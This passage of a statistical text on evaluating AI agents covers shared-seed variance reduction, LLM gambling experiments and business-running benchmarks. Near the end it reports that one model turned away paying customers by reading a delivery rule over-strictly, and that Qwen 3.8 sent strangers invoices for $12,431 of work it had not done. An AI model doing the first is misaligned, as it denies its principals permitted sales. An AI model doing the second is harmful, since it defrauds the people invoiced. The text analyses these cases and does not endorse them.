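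The evaluator can give the agent and the baseline the same luck, instead of estimating it, and hope that it cancels out. Bridge players have long done this in duplicate tournaments, where several pairs play the same deals and compare their scores. In a computer game, the evaluator can reuse the *seed*, the number from which the program generates all its random events.

Let X be the agent's result with a given seed and Y the baseline's result with the same seed. If both have standard deviation σ and their correlation is ρ, then

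Var(X − Y) = σ² + σ² − 2ρσ² = 2σ² × (1 − ρ).

When two agents run on separate seeds, the correlation ρ between their scores is zero, and the difference between their scores has variance 2σ², where σ² is the variance of each agent's score. If running both agents on the same seeds raises ρ to 0.9, the variance of the difference falls to 0.2σ², so the evaluator needs only a tenth as many pairs of episodes for the same precision.

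In blackjack, a correlation that high is plausible for two similar policies. If they make the same decisions in 90% of hands and receive the same cards, their results can differ only in the remaining 10%, so only those hands contribute to the variance of the difference. This requires a separate seed for every hand. If both policies draw from one continuing sequence of cards, the first extra card one of them takes shifts all its later cards, and the two no longer play the same hands.

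Roulette doesn't have this problem with the order of events, but sharing the spins can still be useless or harmful. If the agent always bets on red and the random policy picks red or black, they make the same bet half the time, and the difference is then zero. In the other half, one usually wins when the other loses, so the correlation is only 0.05. If the baseline always bets on black, the correlation is −0.90, and sharing the spins nearly doubles the variance of the difference. An evaluator who knows the baseline's expected score can avoid this by using the formula of Davidson and colleagues, since (1 − ρ²) is never greater than 1.

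In *Seeding for Success*, Goodman, Perez-Liebana and Lucas (2025) measured how much of the luck in 15 tabletop games comes from the random seed. For most games, they chose 200 seeds and played 1,000 matches with each, using tree-search programs that made their own random choices. If the seed didn't matter, the first player's win rate would be about the same for every seed, but in poker it ranged from 0% to 100%.

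They then calculated how much an evaluator would gain by playing each seed twice, with the players swapping seats. Let p be the first player's chance of winning with a given seed when both are equally good. A player's number of wins in the two games then has variance 2p(1 − p). If p is 0 or 1, each player wins once and the luck cancels completely. If p is one half, swapping seats doesn't reduce the variance.

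This reduced the variance per game by 18% or less in ten of the eleven games with published figures, and not at all in Dots and Boxes, which is deterministic. In poker, the eleventh, the variance fell from 0.249 to 0.113, so the evaluator would need fewer than half as many games. The poker players started with only five big blinds, and a match often ended after one hand, so the first deal frequently decided the winner.

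The seed mattered more when the players were better. Random players in the board game Catan won about equally often with every seed because they could not exploit a good starting position. With a stronger program, the first player's win rate ranged from 4% to 56% across the middle 95% of seeds. This suggests that sharing seeds will help least when the baseline is a random policy, because its results depend little on the seed. A competent reference player that makes mostly the same choices as the agent will usually be a better baseline.

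Duplicate matches are also hard to organize with people because they remember the cards. Davidson and colleagues describe a tournament that needed 432 decks shuffled in advance for 72 hands at six tables. When someone turned over a card too early at one table, the organizers had to discard that hand at all six. In their three-player computer matches, duplicate play meant trying all six seating orders, and it increased the standard error for five of the nine programs.

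### Shared luck in a test with software tools

Two agents that start with the same random seed may still get different luck. If each database search uses the next random number, and one agent searches twice while the other searches once, they draw different random numbers from then on. Sakib (2026), in *Luck Is Not Skill*, avoided this by tying each random draw to a named event, such as the second attempt to look up a particular order. Two agents that both make that second attempt get the same draw, whatever else they have done. The results can still differ, because one agent may have changed the order in the meantime.

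Sakib trained a small language model to handle customer requests in a simulated office where software tools sometimes failed. The training method compares eight attempts at the same request and reinforces the better ones. In half the runs, all eight attempts faced the same schedule of failures.

Before training, the schedule accounted for 33% to 38% of the variance in the model's reward on a given request. This share is the correlation ρ between the rewards of two attempts that face the same schedule, so using the same schedule for both reduced the variance of the difference in their rewards by about a third. AIVAT achieves a much larger reduction in poker. Most of the variance remained because the model's own choices were random and because the same failure could ruin one attempt and not another.

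More precise comparisons didn't clearly improve learning. Before most of the training runs, Sakib decided that success would require shared schedules to raise the average true success rate during training by at least 0.03, with an improvement in all three pairs of training runs. The average difference was +0.037, but the three pairs gave +0.054, −0.002 and +0.059, so the result failed the second requirement. In a second experiment, where the tools worked but the grader wrongly rejected 10% of successful attempts, the average difference was only +0.003, with a 95% range from −0.029 to +0.033. Three pairs are too few to rule out a useful benefit in either experiment.

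Sharing the schedule also left nothing to compare in just over half of the training groups, because all eight attempts in the group received the same reward. This happened in only about 13% of groups with separate schedules.

Shared luck improves comparisons but makes the average score less certain. As with repeated runs on the same task, eight attempts with one schedule give only about as much information as 2.3 attempts with different schedules if ρ is 0.35. An evaluator should therefore run only one agent episode and one baseline episode per seed.

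### When the evaluator can't use these methods

Exact scoring requires the complete rules, every probability and enough computing power to solve the game. AIVAT doesn't need an exact solution, but the evaluator must have the probabilities of the random events it corrects for and a value function good enough to predict their effects. Sharing seeds requires neither the probabilities nor a value function, but the evaluator must be able to replay the same random events. In a test with real customers or live markets, all three methods may be impossible.

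A precise score also misses any weakness that the chosen opponent doesn't exploit. Provost and colleagues illustrate this with rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who picks each move with probability one third, every move has an expected value of zero. An agent that always plays rock therefore has no regret, although any opponent who notices can beat it every time. Their poker program doesn't adapt to its opponents either, so the benchmark detects choices that lose money against that program but not habits that an adaptive player could exploit.

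None of these methods removes the variation caused by the agent's own inconsistency. If a blackjack agent plays well in some episodes and randomly in others, its regret will still vary widely between episodes, no matter how precisely the evaluator scores each choice.

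## Language models in games and businesses that lose money

The slot machine with a 10% house edge, which returns three times the stake with probability 0.3, comes from an experiment in *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2025). Six language models started each game with $100 and could bet or stop before each round. Every stake was $10 in half the games, and the model chose its stakes in the rest. The researchers combined each kind of stake with 32 prompts, some of which told the model to set itself a target or stated the chance of winning. Each model played 50 games with each of the 64 combinations, or 1,600 games for each kind of stake.

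Since the edge is constant, a model's expected loss is 10% of the total it is expected to wager, however it bets and whenever it stops. The table compares this prediction with the reported losses, using per-game averages from the expanded 2026 version of the paper.

| Model | Stakes | Total wagered | Predicted loss | Observed loss | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | fixed | $17.93 | $1.79 | $1.69 | $0.46 |
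| GPT-4.1-mini | fixed | $25.56 | $2.56 | $1.60 | $0.55 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | fixed | $58.44 | $5.84 | $5.34 | $0.83 |
| Claude-3.5-Haiku | fixed | $51.49 | $5.15 | $4.90 | $0.78 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | fixed | $90.11 | $9.01 | $9.96 | $1.03 |
| Gemma-2-9B | fixed | $37.89 | $3.79 | $4.25 | $0.67 |
| GPT-4o-mini | variable | $128.30 | $12.83 | $11.00 | at least $1.89 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | variable | $82.30 | $8.23 | $7.41 | at least $1.03 |
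| Gemini-2.5-Flash | variable | $176.68 | $17.67 | $27.00 | at least $3.06 |
| Claude-3.5-Haiku | variable | $483.12 | $48.31 | $51.77 | at least $3.17 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | variable | $569.95 | $57.00 | $59.63 | at least $3.67 |
| Gemma-2-9B | variable | $182.13 | $18.21 | $16.99 | at least $2.26 |

The standard errors follow from the machine's rules. One bet has a variance of 1.89 times the square of the stake, or 189 for a $10 bet, and the variances of successive bets add up. GPT-4o-mini averaged 1.79 fixed bets per game, so the luck in one game has a standard deviation of √(1.79 × 189), or $18.40. Dividing by √1,600, for 1,600 games, gives a standard error of $0.46. With variable stakes, the calculation needs the size of every bet, so the table gives the smallest possible value, which assumes that all of a model's stakes were equal.

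Eleven of the twelve losses are within two standard errors of the prediction. This suggests that the records are sound, but it is not evidence of how well the models played. A model's average loss adds no information about its decisions beyond the total wagered.

### The exception

With variable stakes, Gemini lost $9.33 more per game than predicted. This gap is 3.1 times the smallest possible standard error, but the true standard error is larger because Gemini's bets varied in size. Lee and colleagues describe bets of $5 to $100. Given that range and Gemini's average bet of about $45, the standard error is at most $4.42, so the gap is at least 2.1 standard errors. Across twelve comparisons, luck alone would produce at least one gap of 2.1 or more standard errors about a third of the time, but one of 3.1 or more only about 3% of the time.

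However, the sample prompt in the paper lets the model bet its whole balance, which could be far more than $100. A player who starts with $100 and bets everything each time has $2,700 after three wins in a row. If the fourth bet loses, the player has wagered $4,000 in total but lost only $100, the same as if the first bet had lost. If it wins, the profit is $8,000. Gemini's extra losses over 1,600 games come to about $14,900, so two such wins in place of losses would have more than made up for them.

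The spread of the final results would hide this kind of luck, because everyone who goes broke loses exactly $100, no matter how much they had won earlier. The 95% range for Gemini's average stake, $38.40 to $54.50, is wide for about 6,300 bets, which may be a sign of some very large bets. But an accounting error could also have caused the gap, since the paper mentions rare bets larger than the balance, and it isn't clear how the game settled them. Adding up the squares of the individual stakes would show whether luck is a plausible explanation.

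### Was any model worse than chance?

No model could do worse than chance per dollar wagered on this machine, but whether a model did worse than chance per game depends on when the random player quits. All six models with fixed stakes made more than one bet on average, so each had a larger expected loss than a random player who quits half the time, whose expected loss is $1. Their expected losses were still far smaller than the full $100 lost by a random player who never quits.

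GPT-4o-mini wagered the least, so its expected loss came closest to that of the first random player. Its observed loss was $1.69. The 69-cent difference is only 1.5 standard errors, so even 1,600 games are too few to establish it from the losses. Confirming it would take more than 4,000 games by the sample-size formula.

Counting bets answers the question with far fewer games. GPT-4o-mini made 1.79 bets per game, while the random player averaged one. Even if the number of bets had a standard deviation of three, about 90 games would be enough to detect the difference. GPT-4o-mini therefore had a larger expected loss than this random player, but only because it played longer. A policy of never betting would have beaten every model in the table.

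### Bankruptcies and rising stakes

Lee and colleagues mainly wanted to know what makes the models take more risk, and their bankruptcy rates are better evidence on that question than the average loss. Between 0% and 3.1% of each model's games ended in bankruptcy when stakes were fixed, compared with 5.4% (Gemma) to 72.3% (LLaMA) when stakes were variable.

Such large differences show up in small samples. GPT-4o-mini never went bankrupt with fixed stakes but did so in 21.3% of games with variable stakes. About 30 games of each kind would usually be enough to detect this difference, and about seven of each would be enough for LLaMA. Detecting the difference in GPT-4o-mini's average losses would take at least 300 games of each kind, because chance also affects the size of each loss.

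The paper also reports that after a loss, the models' stake as a share of the balance rose by an average of 58% with variable stakes and 10% with fixed ones, counting every decrease as zero. The 10% arises because a fixed $10 stake is a larger share of a smaller balance. Because decreases count as zero, a player who picks stakes at random would also score well above zero. Suppose a player stakes $10 or $20 with equal probability, from a balance so large that one bet hardly changes it. The stake doubles a quarter of the time, halves a quarter of the time and otherwise stays the same, so the average rise is 25% even though the player ignores the results. Comparing the models with a random player that has the same spread of stakes would show how much of the 58% is a response to losing.

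Unlike fixed stakes, variable stakes let the model choose its bets and bet more than $10. To separate the effects of these two differences, the 2026 version gave three of the models the same maximum bet in both kinds of game. With fixed stakes the model had to bet the maximum, and with variable stakes it could bet any amount up to the maximum. Averaged over the three models, the bankruptcy rate was 7 to 45 percentage points higher with variable stakes at every maximum from $10 to $70.

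Gemini's games with a $70 maximum show why bankruptcy rates don't translate directly into losses. It wagered $188 per game with fixed stakes and went bankrupt in 20% of games, compared with $282 and 62% with variable stakes. The predicted losses are $18.80 and $28.20 per game, so the bankruptcy rate tripled while the expected loss rose by only half. If both the bankruptcy rates and the predicted losses are right, Gemini must have finished about $89 ahead on average in the variable-stakes games where it didn't go bankrupt, compared with less than $2 in the fixed-stakes ones.

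Longer play again explains part of the effect. Lee and colleagues therefore compared how many games had ended in bankruptcy by the time the model had wagered a given total. Games with variable stakes had more bankruptcies in all 24 comparisons, but the comparisons applied six thresholds to the same four sets of games, so they are far from independent. The researchers also chose the thresholds after the runs and had only 50 games per cell.

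An experiment with LLaMA gives a clearer picture of the cause.

| Rule for stakes | Bankruptcies | Average rounds | Average stake | Bet again after first loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always $70 | 2% of 100 games | 1.0 | $67.80 | 18% |
| Model chooses once, up to $70 | 5% of 200 games | 1.9 | $36.60 | 45% |
| Model chooses every round, up to $70 | 85% of 100 games | 15.9 | $30.90 | 100% |
| Model chooses every round, up to $100 | 80% of 100 games | 15.1 | $31.10 | 100% |

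When LLaMA could choose a new stake every round, it always bet again after its first loss, and most games ended in bankruptcy even though its average stake was less than half of the fixed $70. Based on the rounds and stakes in the table, its expected loss was about $7 per game with the fixed stake and about $49 when it chose its own. The harm came from continuing to play, so LLaMA's results should be compared with those of a policy that stops.

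In another experiment, the prompt said that the game had a negative expected value and that stopping at once was best. With variable stakes, this lowered Gemini's bankruptcy rate from 32% to 2%, but LLaMA's only from 82% to 47%.

A prompt's apparent effect also depends on which prompts it is compared with. Among prompts with the same number of instructions, models told both the payout and the chance of winning went bankrupt 5 to 8 percentage points less often than models that weren't. Across all prompts, they went bankrupt more often, but prompts with both facts also tended to contain more of the other instructions.

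### Goals and the size of the gamble

Lee and colleagues tested the effect of goals in a second game, where the model could leave or choose among three gambles. Each gamble lost 10% of the stake on average, but the chances of winning ranged from 50% to 10%, with larger prizes for less likely wins. When the prompt told the model to set its own target, the bankruptcy rate rose from about 19% to 36%, pooled over six models and 2,400 games per condition. For the two models with downloadable weights combined, it rose by only 2 points, which could be luck.

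The models with a target also chose the riskiest gamble more often, in 38% to 42% of decisions instead of 26% to 32%. This can be sensible, because the theory of bold play shows that a player trying to reach a fixed target in a losing game should prefer a few large gambles to many small ones. Raising the target during play is harder to defend, because it keeps the player in a losing game for longer. The models raised targets they had stated outright in 25% to 37% of games with the goal prompt and almost never without it.

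### Three personas and three machines

In *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models*, Dubedy (2026) also let a model choose its stakes and when to stop, but varied its persona. GPT-4.1 acted as a rich person with $10,000, a middle-income person with $500 or a poor person with $50. Each persona played 50 sessions on each of three slot machines, with at most 50 rounds per session.

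The rich persona lasted 1.1 rounds on average, the middle-income one 7.8 and the poor one 37.4. Each count includes the decision to stop, so the rich persona placed only 16 bets in 150 sessions. All its sessions were shorter than any middle-income or poor session. When two groups don't overlap, three sessions of each are enough for a significant result in a one-sided test at the 5% level.

The cause of the difference is less certain. Dubedy attributes it to prospect theory, which holds that people take more risk when they see themselves as losing. But the prompt told the rich persona to "avoid unnecessary risk" and the poor one to "take calculated risks", so GPT-4.1 may have just followed instructions. Giving a rich persona the poor persona's instructions would separate these explanations in a way that more sessions with the same prompts would not.

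An agent can play longer and still lose less money. One machine doubled the stake with probability 0.35, which gives a house edge of 30%. The middle-income persona wagered about $176 per session, averaged over all three machines. If it wagered that much on this machine, it would lose about $53 on average, more than the poor persona could lose altogether.

On another machine, the chance of winning started at 40% and rose by 5 points after each loss, up to 80%. If the chance returned to 40% after each win, a player who always bet the same amount would win about 45% of rounds and lose nearly 10% of the total wagered. A player who bet little at first and much more after three losses in a row, when the chance had reached 55%, could expect a profit. Raising the stake after losses, which Lee and colleagues treat as a sign of gambling addiction, is a skill on this machine. GPT-4.1 was not told how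 any of the machines worked, and it gave this one nearly the same average fairness rating as the machine with the 30% edge.

### Fifteen businesses with unknown odds

Nobody knows the edge in a real business, and it changes with the product, the price and the season. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* (MMM-Bench), released in December 2026, had three models each invent and run five real businesses. Each business started with $1,000 and could advertise, take payments and hire software agents, but could not send unsolicited messages, and all fifteen lost money (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*).

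| Model | Profit of each business | Average | Standard error | Sales | Revenue per dollar spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | −$18, −$30, −$64, −$81, −$254 | −$89 | $43 | 0 | $0 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | −$95, −$104, −$134, −$177, −$503 | −$203 | $76 | 11 | $0.41 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | −$130, −$265, −$273, −$303, −$311 | −$256 | $33 | 1 | $0.09 |

Astra ranks first by profit although it sold nothing. Its lead over Fable is $113, with a standard error of about $88, so five businesses per model are too few to show which of the two loses less. If the observed spreads are typical, confirming the lead would take about 19 businesses per model. One business, which printed funeral programs, accounts for half of Fable's total loss. Astra's lead over Neon is about three standard errors, which is just significant after correction for three comparisons. Fable and Neon are less than one standard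 error apart.

A policy that did nothing would have made $0 and beaten every business. Faisal reports that Andon Labs described Astra as winning by "calculating that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy." A Chinese news report, 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), adds Andon Labs' remark that Astra's conclusion was based more on pessimism than on data. Doing nothing is the best policy on the slot machine because the odds are known, but here it only did better than what the models tried, and a good business might have made a profit.

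Fifteen losses don't rule that out. If each business had an 18% chance of making a profit, all fifteen would still lose money about 5% of the time. For a single model with five businesses, the same calculation allows for a chance of profit as high as 45%. The average result is even less certain, because a rare success might earn far more than a typical failure loses, like a slot-machine jackpot that hasn't come up yet. The trial also lasted only 77 hours, which is too short to judge a business that loses money at first and earns it back from returning customers.

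The last column of the table divides revenue by spending, much as loss per unit wagered divides the loss by the stakes. This measure changes the order, putting Fable first and Astra last, but the figures rest on only twelve sales. At Fable's rate of sales per dollar spent, Astra would have made about three sales on average, and none about 6% of the time. Fable sold something in four of its five businesses and Neon in one of five, a difference that luck alone would produce about one time in ten.

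Dividing by spending is also less justified here than in a casino. A roulette player who doubles their bets doubles their expected loss, but a business that doubles its advertising may reach worse customers or finally reach enough good ones. Deciding how much to spend is therefore part of the skill the trial measures, and neither column is a complete score.

The agents' decisions are more informative than their profits. Faisal reports that Astra spent just $65 per business on advertising and read the 24-hour delivery rule so strictly that it turned away paying customers. Reviewing such choices can show that an agent gave up sales, even if the trial is too short to measure their value.

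Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes an earlier trial in which seven models each had $300, a computer and 72 hours to make as much money as possible. None earned any revenue and almost every agent spent most of its time asleep, which left even less basis for ranking them. The agents spent about $360 in transactions, but running the models cost about $2,800, a kind of expense that MMM-Bench leaves out when calculating profit. One run per model can't show which is best at business, but it did show that Qwen 3.8 was capable of sending strangers invoices totaling $12,431 for work it had not done.

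### The best of three simulated companies

Simulation makes longer trials possible. *CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) tested 16 models on running a simulated software company for 500 days, starting with $1 million and no customers. Each model had three runs, and 25 of the 48 runs ended in bankruptcy. The ranking uses each model's best run.

| Player | Final cash in best run | Bankruptcies |
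|---|---|---|
| Rule-based program | $15.8 million | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | $12.6 million | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11.3 million | 2 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.4 million | 1 of 3 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | $0.4 million | 0 of 3 |

The other twelve models finished with less than $0.1 million in their best runs. A policy that spent nothing would keep its $1 million, minus any unavoidable running costs. If those costs are small, doing nothing would beat the best runs of 13 of the 16 models.

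Ranking by the best run favors inconsistent policies. GPT-5.6 Sol went bankrupt in two of its runs, so its average final cash was about $3.8 million. Suppose a policy has a one-in-three chance of earning $11.3 million in each run and otherwise goes bankrupt. Its best of three runs will be $11.3 million about 70% of the time, ranking it above a policy that earns $5 million every time.

Three runs also give little information about the risk of bankruptcy. Even the largest possible difference, three bankruptcies against none, has a probability of 5% in a one-sided test if two models are equally likely to fail. How long the models survive can be more informative. Grok 4.20 lasted an average of 36 days, while Qwen 3.7 Max survived all 500 days in every run, and it is hard to attribute that gap to luck.

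All the models finished below the rule-based program, which uses no language model. It keeps prices fixed, concentrates on a few customer groups and adjusts computing capacity to recent use. Chen and colleagues chose its settings by trying many combinations and keeping the best, so its $15.8 million is also a selected result. If they used the same random seed for the search and the final score, the settings may partly fit the luck of that seed, as the blackjack networks fitted the luck of their training night.

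The comparison still shows that a simple fixed policy can do very well in this simulation, which a random baseline would not show. It is weaker evidence that the best models can't match the program. If Claude Fable 5 had a 60% chance of beating the program in each run, it would still fail to beat it in all three runs about 6% of the time. The models' three runs also shared one seed, so they show how much the agents vary under similar market conditions, but not how they would do in other markets.

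### What five runs can rank

Another simulation, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, gives a model $500 to run a vending machine for a simulated year and ranks models by their average final balance over five runs. The machine costs $2 a day, so a model that did nothing would run out of money after 250 days, and the simulation would end soon afterwards with a balance of zero. Doing nothing is a poor policy here, and every model in the top ten did much better.

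| Rank | Model | Average final balance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 ± $1,074 |
| 2 | Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 ± $2,094 |
| 3 | Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 ± $1,181 |
| 4 | GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 ± $1,338 |
| 5 | Grok 4.6 | $9,047 ± $1,604 |
| 10 | GPT-5.6 Terra | $7,343 ± $373 |

The strength of the evidence for this ranking depends on whether the ± figures are standard errors or standard deviations of single runs. If they are standard errors, GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Opus 5 by 1.8 standard errors of the difference, which is not significant with five runs each. If they are standard deviations, the standard errors are smaller by a factor of √5 and the lead is 4.1 standard errors. Under either reading, no two adjacent models from second to tenth place differ by more than two standard errors. Claude Opus 5 leads Claude Opus 4.7 by only $245, at most a quarter of a standard error.

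Five runs can therefore separate the top of this list from the bottom, but cannot reliably rank the models in between. They are also enough to show that even the best model falls far short of a strong human strategy. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page cites an estimate by Andon Labs that such a strategy could earn roughly $63,000 in a year. On a scale where doing nothing scores zero and that strategy scores 100%, GPT-6 Astra scores about 25% and the tenth-place model about 12%.
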